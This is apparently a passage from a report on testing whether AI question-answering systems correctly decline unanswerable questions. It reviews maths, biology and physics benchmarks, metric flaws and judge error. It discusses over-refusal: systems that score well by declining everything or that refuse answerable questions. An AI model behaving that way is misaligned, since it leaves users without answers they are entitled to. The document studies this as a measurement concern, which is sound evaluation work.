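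The researchers interrupted the reasoning at several points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had reasoned until it reached the length limit, it answered "I don't know" at one of these points. They also asked the model to explain why the problem had no answer, and it often gave the correct reason.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model given many chances to say "I don't know" may say it once by luck, and asking why a problem can't be answered reveals that the problem is unanswerable. The experiment would also need to try the same prompts on solvable problems to show how often models invent a flaw.

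A second experiment avoids both difficulties. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations as the models worked through solvable and unsolvable problems. By the end of the reasoning, its accuracy in telling the two apart was usually above 80%. The models' internal state therefore contains information about whether a problem is solvable, though the classifier may partly be detecting the odd wording of problems that software has altered.

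Monitoring this signal and prompting the model to reconsider raised the share of flawed problems that Qwen3-14B declined from 54.2% to 78.2%, while its accuracy on solvable problems fell only from 66.6% to 65.0%. Without the intervention, it gave the correct reason on 48.2% of the flawed problems, so about one in nine of its refusals had the wrong explanation. A builder could combine this kind of prompt with the *ELOQ* classifier, which also uses a generator's internal state, but the results for maths don't show how well that would work.

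### Tests on scientific papers

LitQA2, an early test for literature-based systems, is a set of 248 multiple-choice biology questions. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues based the questions on obscure findings that appear in the body of a recent paper but not in its abstract (*Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge*, 2024). They dropped any question that a person or an existing AI system could answer from another source. Every question offers the option "insufficient information".

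Their system, PaperQA2, chose that option 21.9% of the time. It was right on 85.2% of the questions it answered and 66.0% of all questions. People who had a biology-related PhD, or were studying for one, were right on 73.8% of the questions they answered and 67.7% of all questions. The people therefore got about as many right as PaperQA2 but made roughly twice as many errors. With the penalties in the main example, PaperQA2 scores about 7 per 100 questions and the people about −33.

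That comparison may be unfair to the people. The researchers offered them $3 to $12 per question to get as many right as possible. If wrong answers carried no penalty, guessing made sense, so their errors don't show that they were bad at recognising what they didn't know. The headline figures also don't separate justified refusals from false ones.

LitQA2 is still a good model of how to check for overfitting. After finishing most of the engineering, the team wrote 101 new questions and found no significant difference in accuracy between these and the original 147, which is good evidence that they hadn't simply tuned the system to the original questions.

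*ResearchQA* (Imran and Solanky, 2026) has 6,211 questions, each about one of 494 papers in eight fields. Some questions rest on a false premise or ask for something the paper doesn't report, such as placebo results from a study with no placebo group. Eight models scored between 0.478 and 0.870 for "refusal correctness" on these questions.

The name is misleading because a response passes if it refuses or if every passage it quotes appears in the paper. A model could accept the false premise, describe the imaginary placebo group and still pass by quoting a genuine sentence about something else. It could also correct the premise and fail because one quotation contained a small error. If each quotation independently had an 82% chance of matching the paper, a response with three quotations would pass only 55% of the time.

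An earlier version of the measure accepted only quotations from a list prepared in advance, so it failed good refusals that quoted other relevant passages. Replacing it raised scores by about 65 points although the models' behaviour hadn't changed, which shows how much the score depends on the grading rule.

The reported scores are all multiples of 1/23, which suggests that only 23 of the 100 questions in the test run were of this kind. If so, the best models passed 20 and GPT-5.4 passed 18, a difference that chance could easily explain. A language model wrote the questions, and no outside experts have checked them. But the dataset records what is wrong with each premise, so a builder could reuse it with a better rule that requires the response to identify that error and any quotations to be genuine.

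*A Reproducible Benchmark and Evidence-Retrieval Software Framework for Silicon Detector R&D Literature* (Gao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests a system on a much narrower corpus of 378 documents about the sensors that track particles in physics experiments. The main test has 48 questions that the documents answer and 12 that they are not expected to answer. The system declined all 12 when it combined keyword and embedding search and the generator was prompted to decline if the evidence was insufficient.

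A perfect score on 12 questions has the same weakness as a search that finds every known paper in a small test. If the true rate of correct refusals were r, the chance of 12 in a row would be r¹². Setting this to 5% gives

r = 0.05^(1/12) = 0.78

so the 95% lower bound is only 78%. To push the lower bound up to 95%, the team would have needed 59 correct refusals out of 59.

The experiment has two other gaps. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check the 12 questions against every passage, so the corpus may contain answers to some of them. They also don't report how often the system declined the 48 answerable questions, which matters because a program that declined everything would also have scored 12 out of 12. Their comparison of search methods is still useful because it showed that expanding the search through a network of related concepts made the system worse at declining,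 by bringing in plausible passages that didn't support an answer.

### Building a sound test set

Most of the unanswerable questions should be close to the corpus's topic, since even a simple topic check catches those far from it. The removal test by Fischer and colleagues produces such close questions, and the CRUMQs method adds questions that are only partly answerable. For each question, the builder should search the whole corpus with at least two different methods and have a person read the closest passages.

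Every unanswerable question needs an answerable control that is similar in subject, wording and difficulty. Otherwise a system can score well by refusing everything, or by reacting to the style of the questions. The removal test has this control built in, since the system gets each question both with and without the paper.

The proportions of answerable and unanswerable questions in a test matter as much as the questions themselves. Suppose a builder is choosing between two settings. On answerable questions, the lenient setting gives 75% right answers, 5% wrong answers and 20% refusals, while the strict one gives 60%, 3% and 37%. On unanswerable questions, the lenient setting wrongly answers 15% and the strict one 3%. The table gives their scores per 100 questions, using the penalties from the main example.

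| Setting | Half of questions unanswerable | One in five unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | −28.8 | 15.5 |
| Strict | −15.5 | 11.5 |

A test with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions would favour the strict setting, but the lenient one is better if fewer than about 27% of users' questions are unanswerable. It is better to test plenty of each kind of question, measure the rates for each kind separately, and weight them by how often that kind occurs in the system's logs. A test that copied the real proportions would have too few examples of rare kinds, such as false presuppositions (about 13% in one sample of chatbot conversations).

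The builder should also split the questions into two sets, using one to choose prompts and thresholds and the other to measure the result. If the same questions serve both purposes, the score will be too high.

Finally, someone has to check the judge. The language models that graded responses for UAEval4RAG agreed with the researchers' labels of acceptable and unacceptable on 81% to 84% of 150 responses, and the AbstentionBench judge was right on 88% of a sample. Suppose a judge is right 84% of the time about good and bad responses alike. If a share t of the responses are really acceptable, the judge will report

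0.84t + 0.16(1 − t) = 0.16 + 0.68t

A perfect system would score 84% and a useless one 16%, and a real difference of 10 points between two systems would shrink to 6.8. The builder can reverse the formula to estimate t, but needs human labels for a few hundred responses to measure the judge's two error rates, which are rarely equal. As well as plain refusals, the sample should include corrections and partial answers, because they will make up most of a good system's responses.

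*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test of whether models call an outside program only when it is relevant. The scoring software couldn't read one model's output format, so it counted unreadable calls as decisions not to call anything. As a result, the model scored 97.5% for abstention but only 10.5% on the cases where a call was appropriate. Without those cases, the scoring error would have made this model look like the most careful one in the test.
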